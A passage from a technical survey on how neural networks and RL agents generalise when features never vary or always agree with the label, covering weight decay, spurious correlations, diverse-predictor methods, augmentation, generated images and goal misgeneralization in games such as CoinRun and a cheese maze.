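| 0.1 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With the same scenes and the same regulariser, a model can either ignore nightfall completely or produce almost no output, depending on a choice that might seem trivial.

Some researchers already exempt biases from weight decay for other reasons. *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions* (2024) does so because biases do not affect how sharply the network's function bends. This practice also gives the better treatment of constant inputs, even when that is not its purpose.

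Unregularised classifiers can behave like the model with the penalised bias. In the long-run limit that Haldar and colleagues studied, training favours the smallest weights and biases that separate the classes by a fixed margin. Their formulas for a two-layer network imply that a neuron's weight on a pixel whose value is always *c* is *c* times the neuron's bias. If the pixel is always mid-grey, coded as 0.5, the weight is half the bias, regardless of the weight's initial value.

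Haldar and colleagues also added borders of such grey pixels to MNIST digits. Smaller changes could fool the network as the borders got wider, even though the borders carried no information. The network was convolutional, so it applied the same weights at every position in the image, and the border pixels had no weights of their own for weight decay to remove.

In separate simulations by Haldar and colleagues, weight decay and smaller starting weights made networks only slightly more robust. The data differed from those used by Melamed and colleagues, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. The simulated examples formed clusters, each with its own constant offset and label. Because the offsets carried information about the labels, they were more like correlated features than constant ones.

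### Relevant and irrelevant constants

Weight decay, a regulariser, is a counterexample to the strong form of the limit claim. If the inputs are centred and training lasts long enough, it can make a network arbitrarily close to invariant to an input that never varied. Deleting the input would make the invariance exact.

Neither method can distinguish constant inputs that matter from those that don't. Weight decay multiplies an unused weight by 1 − ηλ at each update, regardless of the labels or what the input means. Suppose a driving policy has one input for water on the road and another for the colour of the car's roof, and both are zero throughout training. Weight decay shrinks the weights on both at the same rate. The trained policy would ignore both inputs, which is correct for the roof colour, but ignoring water on the road is an error that the dry-trained policy in the driving simulator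 also made.

The information about what to ignore therefore comes from the learning method, which by default treats any input that did not vary as irrelevant. An engineer can adopt this rule deliberately but cannot tell from the training data whether it is right for a particular input. This agrees with the weak form of the limit claim.

### Data that do not lie on a flat surface

These theorems don't guarantee that the road-sign classifier will ignore changes in light, even though its training photographs never varied in light. Dimming a photograph multiplies all its pixel values by the same factor, so if the original lies in a linear subspace, the dimmed version does too. Dimming therefore doesn't move the input in an unused direction whose weights could shrink. A similar problem arises with training points on a circle around the origin. Their distance from the centre is constant, but both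 coordinates vary, so training adjusts the weights on both, and there is no separate weight on the distance for weight decay to shrink.

Melamed and colleagues left curved data as an open problem, and later work has only partly addressed it. Laus and colleagues trained a ReLU network with extra linear layers on data from three separate five-dimensional subspaces. Weight decay again made the network more robust to noise, but they have no theorem for this case. *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index Models* (Parkinson, Ongie and Willett, 2023) partly explains the result. In a network with such layers, a penalty on squared weights favours functions that vary mainly along a few directions of the input. These directions are straight, so the explanation does not cover a feature like distance from the centre.

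*Staying on the Manifold* (Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis, 2025) added random noise that moved each training input along the curved surface containing the data. This helped networks generalise better on highly curved surfaces. However, the noise doesn't change the constant features, so it gives the network no examples away from the surface.

Far from the training data, a network's behaviour depends heavily on its architecture. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains that no data outside the training region make the function bend, so the outermost pieces continue indefinitely and can give confident but badly wrong answers. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm whose controller receives brighter pixels than any in training and outputs an extreme voltage.

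Ziomek and colleagues proved that, for some training sets, the average output of an infinitely wide ReLU network grows without limit as the input moves away from the training data. Adding a single layer norm, which rescales the activity within a layer to a standard size, keeps the average output bounded for every training set. In experiments with finite networks, outputs levelled off with a layer norm and kept growing without one. The network can still change its answer within the bound, however, so a bounded output is not necessarily invariant. The guarantee also depends on which solution training reaches, because Ziomek and colleagues showed that a network with a layer norm can have other weights that fit the training data equally well but allow unlimited outputs.

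*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that, as inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions often approach a constant, the best guess a model could make without seeing the input. This is a kind of invariance, but it also makes the network ignore the core features. A road-sign classifier that behaved this way on very dark photographs would give the same answer for every sign.

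*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) extends the idea of an unused direction to non-linear networks. It represents each input by how much changing each weight would change the network's output for that input. It predicts that the network will do poorly on new inputs whose representations point in directions the training inputs did not cover. In its experiments, a network trained on handwritten digits did badly even on inputs fairly close to its training data.

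The coding of the input matters in this setting too. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, trained a network to predict sin(x) for *x* between −π and π, then tested it between π and 3π. The test error was 155.9% when the input was *x* itself and 0.3% when it was the pair (sin x, cos x). Within the training range, both versions had an error of about 0.3%. The pair has the same value at *x* and *x* + 2π, so any network that uses it as input is invariant to a shift of one full period, which the training range was too short to demonstrate. They also compared the successful network's predictions with a polynomial that nearly matches the sine between −π and π but not beyond. If the polynomial had been the true function, the error outside the training range would have been 99.8%.

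## When a wrong feature always agrees with the label, can a training method choose the right one?

When colour always agrees with the label, the training examples don't determine whether a model should use colour or shape. Training still produces one model or the other, and in a small enough example we can calculate which one and what would change the result.

### The smallest case

Suppose each training example is a square or an ellipse. Its shape, *s*, is +1 for a square and −1 for an ellipse. Its colour, *c*, is always three times its shape, and its label equals its shape. A linear model outputs

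w_s · s + w_c · c = (w_s + 3w_c) · s

so any weights with w_s + 3w_c = 1 fit every example exactly. The pair (1, 0) uses only shape, and the pair (0, 1/3) uses only colour.

Gradient descent that starts with both weights at zero ends at the minimum-norm solution, which is the exact fit with the smallest w_s² + w_c². Here that solution is (w_s, w_c) = (0.1, 0.3), and very weak weight decay leads to almost the same weights. For a square in the ellipses' colour, s = 1 and c = −3, so the output is 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × (−3) = −0.8. This is negative, so the model answers "ellipse", following colour rather than shape.

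An L1 penalty sums the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares, which favours solutions with few non-zero weights. A weight of 1/3 on colour produces the same output as a weight of 1 on shape, so the exact fit with the smallest penalty uses colour alone. The resulting model is invariant to shape instead of colour.

Both penalties depend on a feature's scale, not on whether it determines the label. If the colour feature is *k* times the shape feature, the minimum-norm weights are 1/(1 + k²) on shape and k/(1 + k²) on colour, and the output for the square in the wrong colour is (1 − k²)/(1 + k²).

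| Colour as a multiple of shape | Minimum-norm weights (shape, colour) | Output for a square in the ellipses' colour | Exact fit with the smallest L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (0.1, 0.3) | −0.8 | Colour alone |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | Any mixture |
| 1/3 | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.8 | Shape alone |

Dividing every colour reading by nine reverses the model's answer, although the objects are the same. If both inputs are rescaled to the same spread, as engineers often do, the model gives no definite answer.

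The starting weights matter too. Since colour is always three times shape, each step of gradient descent changes the colour weight three times as much as the shape weight. If the shape weight starts at 0.5 and the colour weight at 0, training ends with a shape weight of 0.55 and a colour weight of 0.15. This model outputs 0.1 for the square in the wrong colour, so it follows shape.

A designer can also change the result deliberately by penalising w_s² + p · w_c² instead. The output for the conflicting square is then (p − 9)/(p + 9), which is positive when *p* is above 9 and approaches 1 as *p* grows. A regulariser can therefore make training favour the right feature, but only because the designer has chosen which feature to penalise more.

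### Features that are easy to learn

In a deep network, the nearest equivalent of scale is how quickly the network learns a feature. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, worked out when it learns the spurious feature first. Let α be the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label, and let βˢ and βᶜ be the strengths of the spurious and core features. The condition is

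βˢ · (2α − 1) > βᶜ

The factor 2α − 1 is the share of agreeing examples minus the share of conflicting ones. If 75% of examples agree, the spurious feature must be more than twice as strong as the core feature for the condition to hold. If all of them agree, any advantage in strength is enough. When the condition holds, the model leans towards the right answer on agreeing examples and the wrong answer on conflicting ones for a period at the start of training.

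The proof assumes that a network stays close to its starting weights, an approximation that suits very wide networks, and it covers only early training. It also does not strictly define "strength", so an engineer could not use it to predict whether a network will learn fur or snow first. But Fazla and Hashemi observed the pattern in a standard image network trained on Waterbirds, a set of images of land and water birds, mostly against matching backgrounds. The network's response to the background alone settled much faster than its response to the bird alone.

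Later training can correct an early preference for a feature if some examples conflict with it, but a perfect correlation leaves no such examples. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as compression, which minimizes the combined length of a description of the rule and a description of the labels the rule fails to predict. With more data, a complex rule can shorten the description of the labels by more than it lengthens the description of the rule. They found that networks switch from simple shortcuts to complex features in the same order as an ideal compressor. A perfectly correlated shortcut leaves no mistakes to describe, so on this account switching to a more complex rule would not shorten the total description, however much data the learner receives.

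Whether a model is wrong to rely on a feature that always agrees with the label depends on the task. *Systematic generalisation with group invariant predictions* (Ahmed, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) calls this arguably desirable, as an application of Occam's razor. If every chair in the training set is red, redness is a reasonable way to recognise chairs, and it becomes doubtful only when the set includes chairs of other colours.

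Which features are easy to learn also depends on the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes ordinary gradient steps on small random batches of data, with Muon, a newer optimiser that makes each update equally large in every direction it changes. Theory for two-layer linear networks suggests how they differ. Starting from tiny weights, gradient descent learns a pattern of strength *s* in a time proportional to 1/*s*, so it finishes learning strong patterns before it has made much progress on weak ones. A simplified version of Muon learns all the patterns at the same rate until each is fully learned.

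Dragutinović and colleagues then added one bright pixel to every MNIST image, in a position that depended on the digit, so the pixel and the handwriting each predicted the label perfectly. When the test images paired a digit with another digit's pixel, the SGD-trained network ended up following the handwriting more often, while the Muon-trained network more often followed the pixel. SGD also reached a higher peak accuracy on digits without the pixel, but Muon did better once the training pixel passed a certain brightness. As in the smallest case, the better method depended on the scale of a feature. The comparison of peaks also relied on outside information, since identifying each network's peak required a test set without the pixel.

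### The yellow gem again

Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line. When it faced the same kind of choice, between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem in most of 102 trials. A natural explanation is that colour is easier to learn because it is present in individual pixels, whereas a network has to compute shape from many pixels.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze and found this explanation at best incomplete. They noticed that the original software shrank each image before the agent received it, which made lines disappear about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. After they redrew the objects to remove this difference, most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when they replaced the red line with a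 green one, many agents chose the line.

The reason seems to be how computers store images. Each pixel has separate red, green and blue values, and yellow combines red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through the red values, the green values or both. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on plain black backgrounds, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the training mazes. When offered a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference. An agent's choice in this test accounted for 56% of the variation in how often it chose the yellow gem over the red line.

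Most of the agents that chose the green line had probably learned to look for green. Someone who tested only those agents might have concluded that they had learned to recognise shape and ignore colour. Their apparent invariance to colour depended on the random seed, much as the outcome in the smallest case depended on the starting weights.

### Do large learning rates help?

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, report that raising the learning rate, the size of each training step, makes models rely less on spurious features across many data sets and architectures. On coloured digits, the choice of rate changed accuracy on test images without the spurious correlation by about 4 percentage points for a simple network and about 31 for a large one.

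But their training data did contain conflicting examples, which made up 2.5% of the coloured digits and 10% of several other sets. The researchers raised the share to 25% for simple networks on two harder tasks. Their explanation of the effect depends on these examples. Early in training, a network follows the spurious feature and gets the conflicting examples wrong. A large learning rate makes its outputs grow quickly, so it becomes very confident in these mistakes. As the outputs grow, the loss from a mistake grows too, while the loss from a correct answer shrinks towards zero.

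The usual classification loss, log(1 + e^(−*m*)), where *m* is the network's margin in favour of the right answer, shows how strong this can be. Suppose *m* is 1 for agreeing examples and −1 for conflicting ones. If 2.5% of the examples conflict, they contribute about 10% of the total loss. If the outputs become five times as large, making the margins 5 and −5, the same examples contribute about 95%. Training then mostly reduces the loss on the conflicting examples, which requires the network to find a feature that classifies them correctly.

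In these experiments, the information about which feature was right came from conflicting examples in the data, and the learning rate affected how much the network used it. If the data has no such examples, they contribute nothing to the loss at any learning rate. A large rate might still change which of the perfectly correlated features a network uses by default, as changing the optimiser did, but these experiments do not show that it would favour the core feature.

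### Fitting the data too well

A learner can also waste information that its data do contain. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, proved this for a mixture of two Gaussian clouds, one for each label. Each input is

x = y · μ_c + θ · y · μ_s + noise

where *y* is the label, +1 or −1, and μ_c and μ_s are the directions of the core and spurious features. The number θ sets how the spurious feature relates to the label. It is 1 in one training environment and has another value in the second, and in use it can be anything from −1 to 1. There are many more input dimensions than examples.

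The theorem concerns classifiers that fit all the training data with a margin, meaning that every example lies on the correct side of the decision boundary and at least a fixed distance from it. For suitable signal strengths and enough dimensions, any learning rule that produces such a classifier has, with at least 99% probability, an error of at least 50% for some value of θ. The required margin can be arbitrarily small, as long as it is above zero.

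With so many dimensions, the useful part of any classifier the rule can find is a weighted sum of the training examples. To give every example a margin, this sum must put substantial weight on the examples from the first environment, which all contain the spurious direction at full strength. The classifier therefore responds at least as strongly to the spurious feature as to the core one, so a value of θ near −1 can cancel or reverse its prediction.

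A classifier with a margin need not use the spurious feature. In the same setting, a classifier that uses only μ_c also fits the data with a margin, but no learning rule can reliably tell it apart from the others. The theorem also doesn't cover all data. For example, when the two environments are the same size and the margin is very small, the proof requires the spurious signal to be considerably stronger than the core signal. Barsbey and colleagues trained most of their networks to 100% training accuracy, and those networks still came to rely less on spurious features.

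Wald and colleagues also gave a method that succeeds where fitting all the training data fails. It trains a separate classifier on half the data from each of two environments, then uses the other half to find a combination of the two whose average output for positive examples is the same in both environments. For a combined classifier *w*, that average is w · μ_c + θ · (w · μ_s). If θ differs between the environments, the averages match only when w · μ_s = 0, which makes the classifier ignore the spurious feature. If θ is 1 in both, the averages match for every *w*, so the requirement excludes no classifier. Like invariant risk minimisation, the method needs the strength of the spurious correlation to vary between environments.

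### Training predictors that disagree

An engineer can look for several rules that fit the training data and choose among them later, rather than accept the one that training reaches by default. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) argues that the standard practice of training a single model hides the fact that other rules also fit. Training several models in the usual way may not reveal this either, because they tend to learn the same easy features.

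*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents DivDis, a method for training predictors to differ. The predictors are output layers, called heads, of a single network. DivDis needs labelled training data and unlabelled data from the setting where people will use the model. Training rewards each head for predicting the known labels and penalises statistical dependence between the heads' predictions on the unlabelled data. Rewarding opposite answers instead would work poorly, because one head could reverse another's answers on the unlabelled data while using the same feature.

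In the simplest case, one head could learn shape and another colour. Both would classify every training example correctly, but they would disagree about an unlabelled square that has the ellipses' colour. The engineer then asks someone to label the examples on which the heads differ most, and keeps the head that gets the most right.

Lee and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds after removing every training image in which the bird and background were mismatched. They scored each method on the combination of bird and background that it handled worst. DivDis reached 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for two models trained independently. Using extra labels to choose between the two independent models raised their score only to 36.0%, presumably because neither relied mainly on the bird.

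Human judgement can replace the labels. In another test, each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle, and zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks. Heat maps of a single training image showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle, so a person who knew the task was to recognise vehicles could immediately choose the vehicle head.

The unlabelled images show that the two features can disagree, but they don't determine which one is right, because swapping the two heads leaves the training objective unchanged. A person makes that choice by supplying a label or reading the heat map. If one head uses shape and the other uses colour, a single correct label is enough to choose between them, but it must be for an example on which the heads disagree.

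Using unlabelled data also requires an assumption about how often the features conflict in it. DivDis works best when the features are unrelated there, so that two yes-or-no features disagree about half the time. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) proposes D-BAT, which trains models to agree on the training data and disagree as much as possible elsewhere, and which works best when the features always conflict in the unlabelled data. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) introduces ACE, which lets the designer set a minimum rate of conflict. ACE pushes the predictors apart only on that share of the unlabelled examples, choosing those on which they already differ most.

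Across six data sets with perfect correlations, ACE with a minimum of 10% did better than the other methods when the true rate was 10%, but its accuracy fell as the true rate rose. With a minimum of 50%, it did best at true rates of 50% or more and poorly below that. Daniels and colleagues could often estimate the rate from changes in the loss on held-out data, but they used the true rates to help set the cut-off for these estimates. They also warn that predictors may learn to disagree about something unrelated to either intended feature, in which case none of the candidates may be worth choosing.

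Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that success also depends on matching the learning algorithm to the unlabelled data. In standard tests, using the second-best algorithm lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, and training more predictors did not solve the problem. So the learner's inductive bias still affects which candidates it finds, even when a person makes the final choice.

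Collecting the unlabelled images may not always be necessary. Scimeca (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, reports that image generators trained only on correlated features can, at certain stages of training, produce new combinations of those features. Training predictors to disagree on these images worked about as well as using collected ones and removed the dependence on shortcuts without extra labels. The generator's inductive bias supplies the missing combinations, but it does not determine which feature is the shortcut and which to keep.

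## How little variation is enough, and can it be manufactured?

When two features always agree in the training data, adding even a few examples where they conflict gives a learner some evidence about which one to ignore. Simple video games are convenient for measuring how many such examples the learner needs, because an experimenter can create a conflict by moving a single object.

### Coins and cheese

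CoinRun is a platform game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues, who also ran the gem-and-line experiment, trained an agent on many different levels that all had the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to a random position, the agent still played competently but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

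"Get the coin", "run to the right" and other rules had all earned the same reward throughout training. The agent's actor, which chose its moves, and its critic, which estimated the reward still to come, learned different wrong rules from the same levels. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the end wall permeable, the actor ran through it in all 114 cases, away from the spot the critic rated highest.

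Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of the training levels made agents run past it far less often, and randomizing it in more levels helped more.

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues replicated the experiment with a different training algorithm. They moved the coin a short way in many levels, rather than a long way in a few. Agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in it. The agent trained with a fixed coin scored about the same whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that it reached moved coins only by accident.

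Results from a maze were less encouraging. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it kept going to that corner after they moved the cheese. They then trained new agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, and varied the size of the region. Larger regions helped, but agents still relied on location until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because location no longer predicted the reward perfectly.

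Longer training episodes can also provide useful variation. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it, unless it has picked up a shield. Agents trained on 25-step episodes kept gathering shields at the expense of apples even after they had destroyed all the monsters. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so those agents had rarely trained without them. Lengthening the training episodes to 100 steps solved the problem.

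The order of training can also matter. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents to reach one coloured shape and then, in most cases, a second one. If the two goals shared a colour, the agents valued that colour more and the second shape less than if both shape and colour changed. Reversing the order of the goals could significantly change which objects an agent preferred.

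### Why rare conflicts may not be enough

If 1% of training levels reward the right rule and penalise the wrong one, the right rule has the higher average reward. But training rarely finds the exact optimum, and a small advantage may not be enough to make it learn the right rule. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved a version of this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025).

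They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent could pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still fall more than some amount *C* short of the best possible return under the right goal. Return is the total reward, with later rewards discounted, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, β their share in deployment, and ε how far below the best average return training might stop. Their first theorem says that if

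α ≤ ε

then at least one of the policies at which training might stop pursues the wrong goal perfectly in deployment, and its average return there is more than βC below the best possible.

Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training mazes. A policy that always goes to the corner gets a return of 1 in those mazes and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.99. If training can stop anywhere within 0.01 of the best average, it can stop at this policy, which would score 0 in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and whether it does depends on the learner's inductive bias.

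Image classifiers have a similar problem. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that a network can overfit a few images that conflict with a shortcut and keep using the shortcut for the rest. They also found that choosing between models and tuning their settings became unreliable when the validation data contained very few such images.

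Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested their theory in three grid-world games, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. They began with ordinary training, drawing levels at random from a fixed mixture. When the cheese was usually in a corner, agents reliably went to it only once about 10% of levels were distinguishing. A game with keys and chests had a similar threshold. When the cheese was usually on a dish, about 1% was enough.

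Even for a single game, the threshold depended on how the researchers coded the input. The agent received the maze as a stack of grids, one marking the cheese and six identical ones marking the dish. When the researchers used only one grid for the dish, ordinary training was fairly robust even with very few distinguishing levels. Extra copies made agents much more likely to pursue the dish. Engineers therefore can't assume that the 2% that worked in CoinRun will be enough elsewhere.

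Longer training can partly substitute for more variation, as we would expect from the theorem if longer training brings the policy closer to the optimum. When 0.1% of the levels in the dish game were distinguishing levels, agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish as training continued beyond 200 million steps. At lower percentages, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training achieved less than most of the methods in the next section did in 200 million.

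### Searching for the levels where an agent fails

Instead of waiting for distinguishing levels to turn up, a training method can look for them. The **regret** of a policy π in a level θ is the return it misses out on:

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where V is the expected return. Minimax regret training imagines an adversary that chooses the mixture of levels Λ on which the policy's average regret is highest, and looks for the policy that does best against this adversary:

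minimise over π: max over Λ of G(π; Λ)

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove in their second theorem that any policy within ε of this minimum is also within ε of the best possible return in deployment, whatever the mixture of levels there. The adversary could have chosen the deployment mixture, so regret in deployment cannot exceed the worst case. If the policy can observe the whole level, some policy has zero regret everywhere, so the minimum is zero and any policy within ε of it has a worst-case regret of at most ε. The guarantee is weaker when the agent cannot observe everything.

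The share α does not appear in this theorem, which holds even if ordinary training would never have produced a distinguishing level. The invariance still depends on variation, because the adversary can choose from every possible level, including those missing from ordinary training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't require the designer to know what the wrong goal is or which levels would expose it. They do assume that the designer can train the agent in those levels once the method has found them, and that the reward there reliably favours the right goal. Someone who can build a maze with the cheese in the middle, and can score the agent's behaviour in it, already has the information that the original training levels lacked.

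The adversary must also choose mazes with high regret, not just low scores. An adversary that minimised the agent's return filled around 80% of its store with mazes in which the agent could not reach the cheese. These mazes have zero regret because no policy could have done better.

Practical methods only approximate this adversary. One keeps a store of levels with high estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. Another, ACCEL, also makes edited copies of the stored levels. In the corner game, when 1% of levels were distinguishing, every regret-based method succeeded and ordinary training failed. ACCEL was robust in all three games at every percentage of distinguishing levels above zero, but only when the researchers gave it the exact best return for each level. When it estimated that return from past attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests.

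ACCEL could not create distinguishing levels when the starting mixture had none, because the researchers allowed only edits that kept a level's type the same. When they allowed edits that could move the cheese anywhere, ACCEL learned the right goal even from a starting mixture in which the cheese was always in the corner. The missing variation came from a human-written editing rule.

### Altered copies and randomised simulators

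For photographs, the usual way to manufacture variation is **augmentation**, which adds altered copies of the training examples with labels that the designer chooses. If the label stays the same under a change *T*, the training loss becomes

L(f) = (1/n) · Σ 𝔼[ ℓ(f(T(xᵢ)), yᵢ) ]

where 𝔼 averages over random choices of *T*. This can settle a tie that the original examples could not. In the example with only red shapes, once the designer adds a blue copy of each square and labels it "square", the rule that answers "heart" for anything that isn't red no longer fits.

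When variation is manufactured, the designer chooses what to vary and assumes that varying it does not change the correct answer. That assumption can be wrong. For example, rotating a road sign by 180 degrees reverses the direction of its arrow. The altered data may also differ from what the real change would produce. Rotating a photograph closely imitates rotating the camera, but darkening a daytime photograph does not add the glare of headlights.

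A simulator can produce situations that are hard to make by altering recordings. In domain randomisation, engineers train an agent on situations that vary at random within a range they have chosen, for example in layout, colour or friction. A hand-built simulator does not need recordings of a wet road, because a programmer can write equations for tyre grip. The information then comes from those equations, and any mistakes in them become part of the training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also mention learned world models, which predict how a scene will change, as a possible source of new situations. Such a model's predictions for a wet road depend on what it learned from its own training data.

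### Images edited by generative models

Image generators can make changes that would be difficult to program, such as putting a duck in a forest. Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, used one to break the link between birds and backgrounds in the Waterbirds images. A segmentation model finds the bird from a text prompt, and Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, replaces it with a bird of the other class without changing the background. An automatic filter discards edits that seem to have failed. On a similar set of cats and dogs, it discarded 75% of the attempts to turn dogs into cats, often because the dog was tiny or missing from the photograph.

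Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, keep each bird and replace its background. They generate four new scenes around each bird from prompts such as "lake", "mountain" and "forest", then train the network to give the same bird similar internal representations in different scenes.

Both methods rely on a person to say which part of the image matters. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) leaves that choice to an algorithm, which groups each class's images by how similar their features are in a pretrained network. *SAGE* then fine-tunes Stable Diffusion to imitate each group and generates extra images of the rare groups. The table compares the three methods by accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the classifier handled worst.

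| Method | What determined the variation | Other sources of information | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, ordinary training → method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yazdan Parast and colleagues | A prompt naming the object to replace | Stable Diffusion; 20–40 images per class, chosen from the rarer combinations; some validation images with known backgrounds | 74.6% → 93.0% |
| Yadav and colleagues | Prompts describing new backgrounds | The FLUX image generator; background labels for training and validation | 70.8% → 92.5% |
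| Luo and colleagues | Automatic grouping of similar images | Stable Diffusion; a pretrained network | 73.2% → 89.5% |

The generated images may not account for all of these large gains. Yadav and colleagues also used a training method that concentrates on the worst group and needs labels for the backgrounds. They report that this method scored 91.6% without generated images, only slightly below their own score. When they left out the step that aligns the representations, their score fell to 89.6%. The generated images seem to have mattered more on the cats and dogs, where the worst-group method scored 67.1% alone and their full method scored 81.7%. They also report only 88.4% on Waterbirds for Yazdan Parast and colleagues' method, so differences of a few points between papers may not mean much.

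None of these tests began with a perfect correlation between bird and background, since the original training sets contained some mismatches. Luo and colleagues' method depends on those mismatches because it generates more images from the rare groups. If no photograph showed a waterbird on land, the method would have no such group to imitate. Luo and colleagues also acknowledge that a rare group may reflect something harmless, such as an unusual pose.

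*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) uses the classifier's mistakes to decide what to generate. Its method, CFKD, edits an image until the classifier changes its answer, then asks a teacher whether the correct answer has changed too. Suppose the classifier has learned to associate blond hair with women. An attempt to turn a blond woman into a "non-blond" person may produce a blond man. The teacher labels this image "blond", and CFKD adds it to the training data. No one has to identify gender as the problem in advance, but the teacher must recognise blond hair.

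The teacher can be a person or another model, including one trained on data without the spurious correlation. Such a model's training data already contained the missing variation. Delzer and Bender found CFKD the most consistently effective of the corrections they compared, although both had worked on the method.

### What the generator had already seen

An image generator that can produce a picture of a duck in a forest has usually been trained on a vast collection of photographs, including many of ducks and forests. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) tested whether generated images add anything to that collection. Classifiers trained on relevant real photographs retrieved from the generator's training data did significantly better than classifiers trained on the generator's images. The generator was therefore a convenient but imperfect way to use existing data. The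 paper leaves open whether generators could add more by producing combinations that are rare or absent in their training data. This may be possible, since generators trained only on correlated features sometimes produced new combinations in the work on diverse predictors.

Generators can also pass on the correlations in their training data. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) describes classifiers that learn to tell which of several collections a photograph came from. The classifiers could still tell the collections apart with images from generators trained on them.

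Editing can introduce a new spurious feature. If all the images of waterbirds on land are generated and nearly all the other images are real, a classifier could learn to go by the background in real photographs and reverse its answer when it detects signs of editing. That rule would fit the generated images but fail on a real photograph of a waterbird in a forest. *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* (2024) found a similar problem in captioning models. One model trained on both real and generated images tended to describe people as women when a test image had been edited. Models trained only on generated images hardly changed their answers, because every group in their training data contained the same traces of editing.

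### More data or a training method?

Whether augmentation is a counterexample to the limit claim depends on what counts as the training data. The claim concerns features that never vary in the training data, so it doesn't apply if the augmented examples count, because augmentation makes those features vary. If only the original collection counts, augmentation is a training method and a counterexample, since an engineer can start with only red shapes and use it to obtain a model that ignores colour.

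A small calculation suggests that the line between data and method is thin. Take the linear model *b* + *w* · *c* from the discussion of weight decay, where the lighting code *c* is the same in every training example and the correct output is always 2. Now add random noise to the code, with mean zero and variance σ², and keep the target at 2. The average squared error is

𝔼[ (b + w · (c + noise) − 2)² ] = (b + wc − 2)² + σ²w²

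The left side is the loss on augmented data, and the right side is the loss on the original data plus a regulariser that penalises only the weight on lighting. The only minimum is w = 0 and b = 2, whatever the value of *c*, whereas the solution under ordinary weight decay depended on how the engineer coded daylight. Any σ² above zero gives the same solution, but gradient descent takes longer to reach it when σ² is very small.

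The strong form of the limit claim also rules out regularisers, so it fails even if augmentation counts as data. An engineer could add the penalty σ²w² directly, without changing any examples, and get the same invariance. The weak form holds whether or not augmentation counts as data, because someone had to choose which input to disturb and decide that the target should stay at 2. If the correct output at night were 1, the same procedure would still train the model to answer 2.

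## Can an architecture guarantee an invariance the data never showed?

An architecture can guarantee an invariance the data never showed if the designer knows the transformation and can compute it. The architecture rules out every function that lacks the invariance, so even an untrained network has it. Designers do this by averaging outputs over transformed copies of the input, sharing weights or moving each input to a standard position. Augmentation trains a network to give the same output for altered copies of the training examples, but altering a new input may still change the output.

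### Averaging over an orbit

Let *f* be any network that gives an image a score, and let G be a finite group of |G| transformations. Write *gx* for the result of applying the transformation *g* to the image *x*. The averaged network is

F(x) = (1/|G|) · Σ f(gx)

where the sum runs over every *g* in G. For any transformation *h* in the group,

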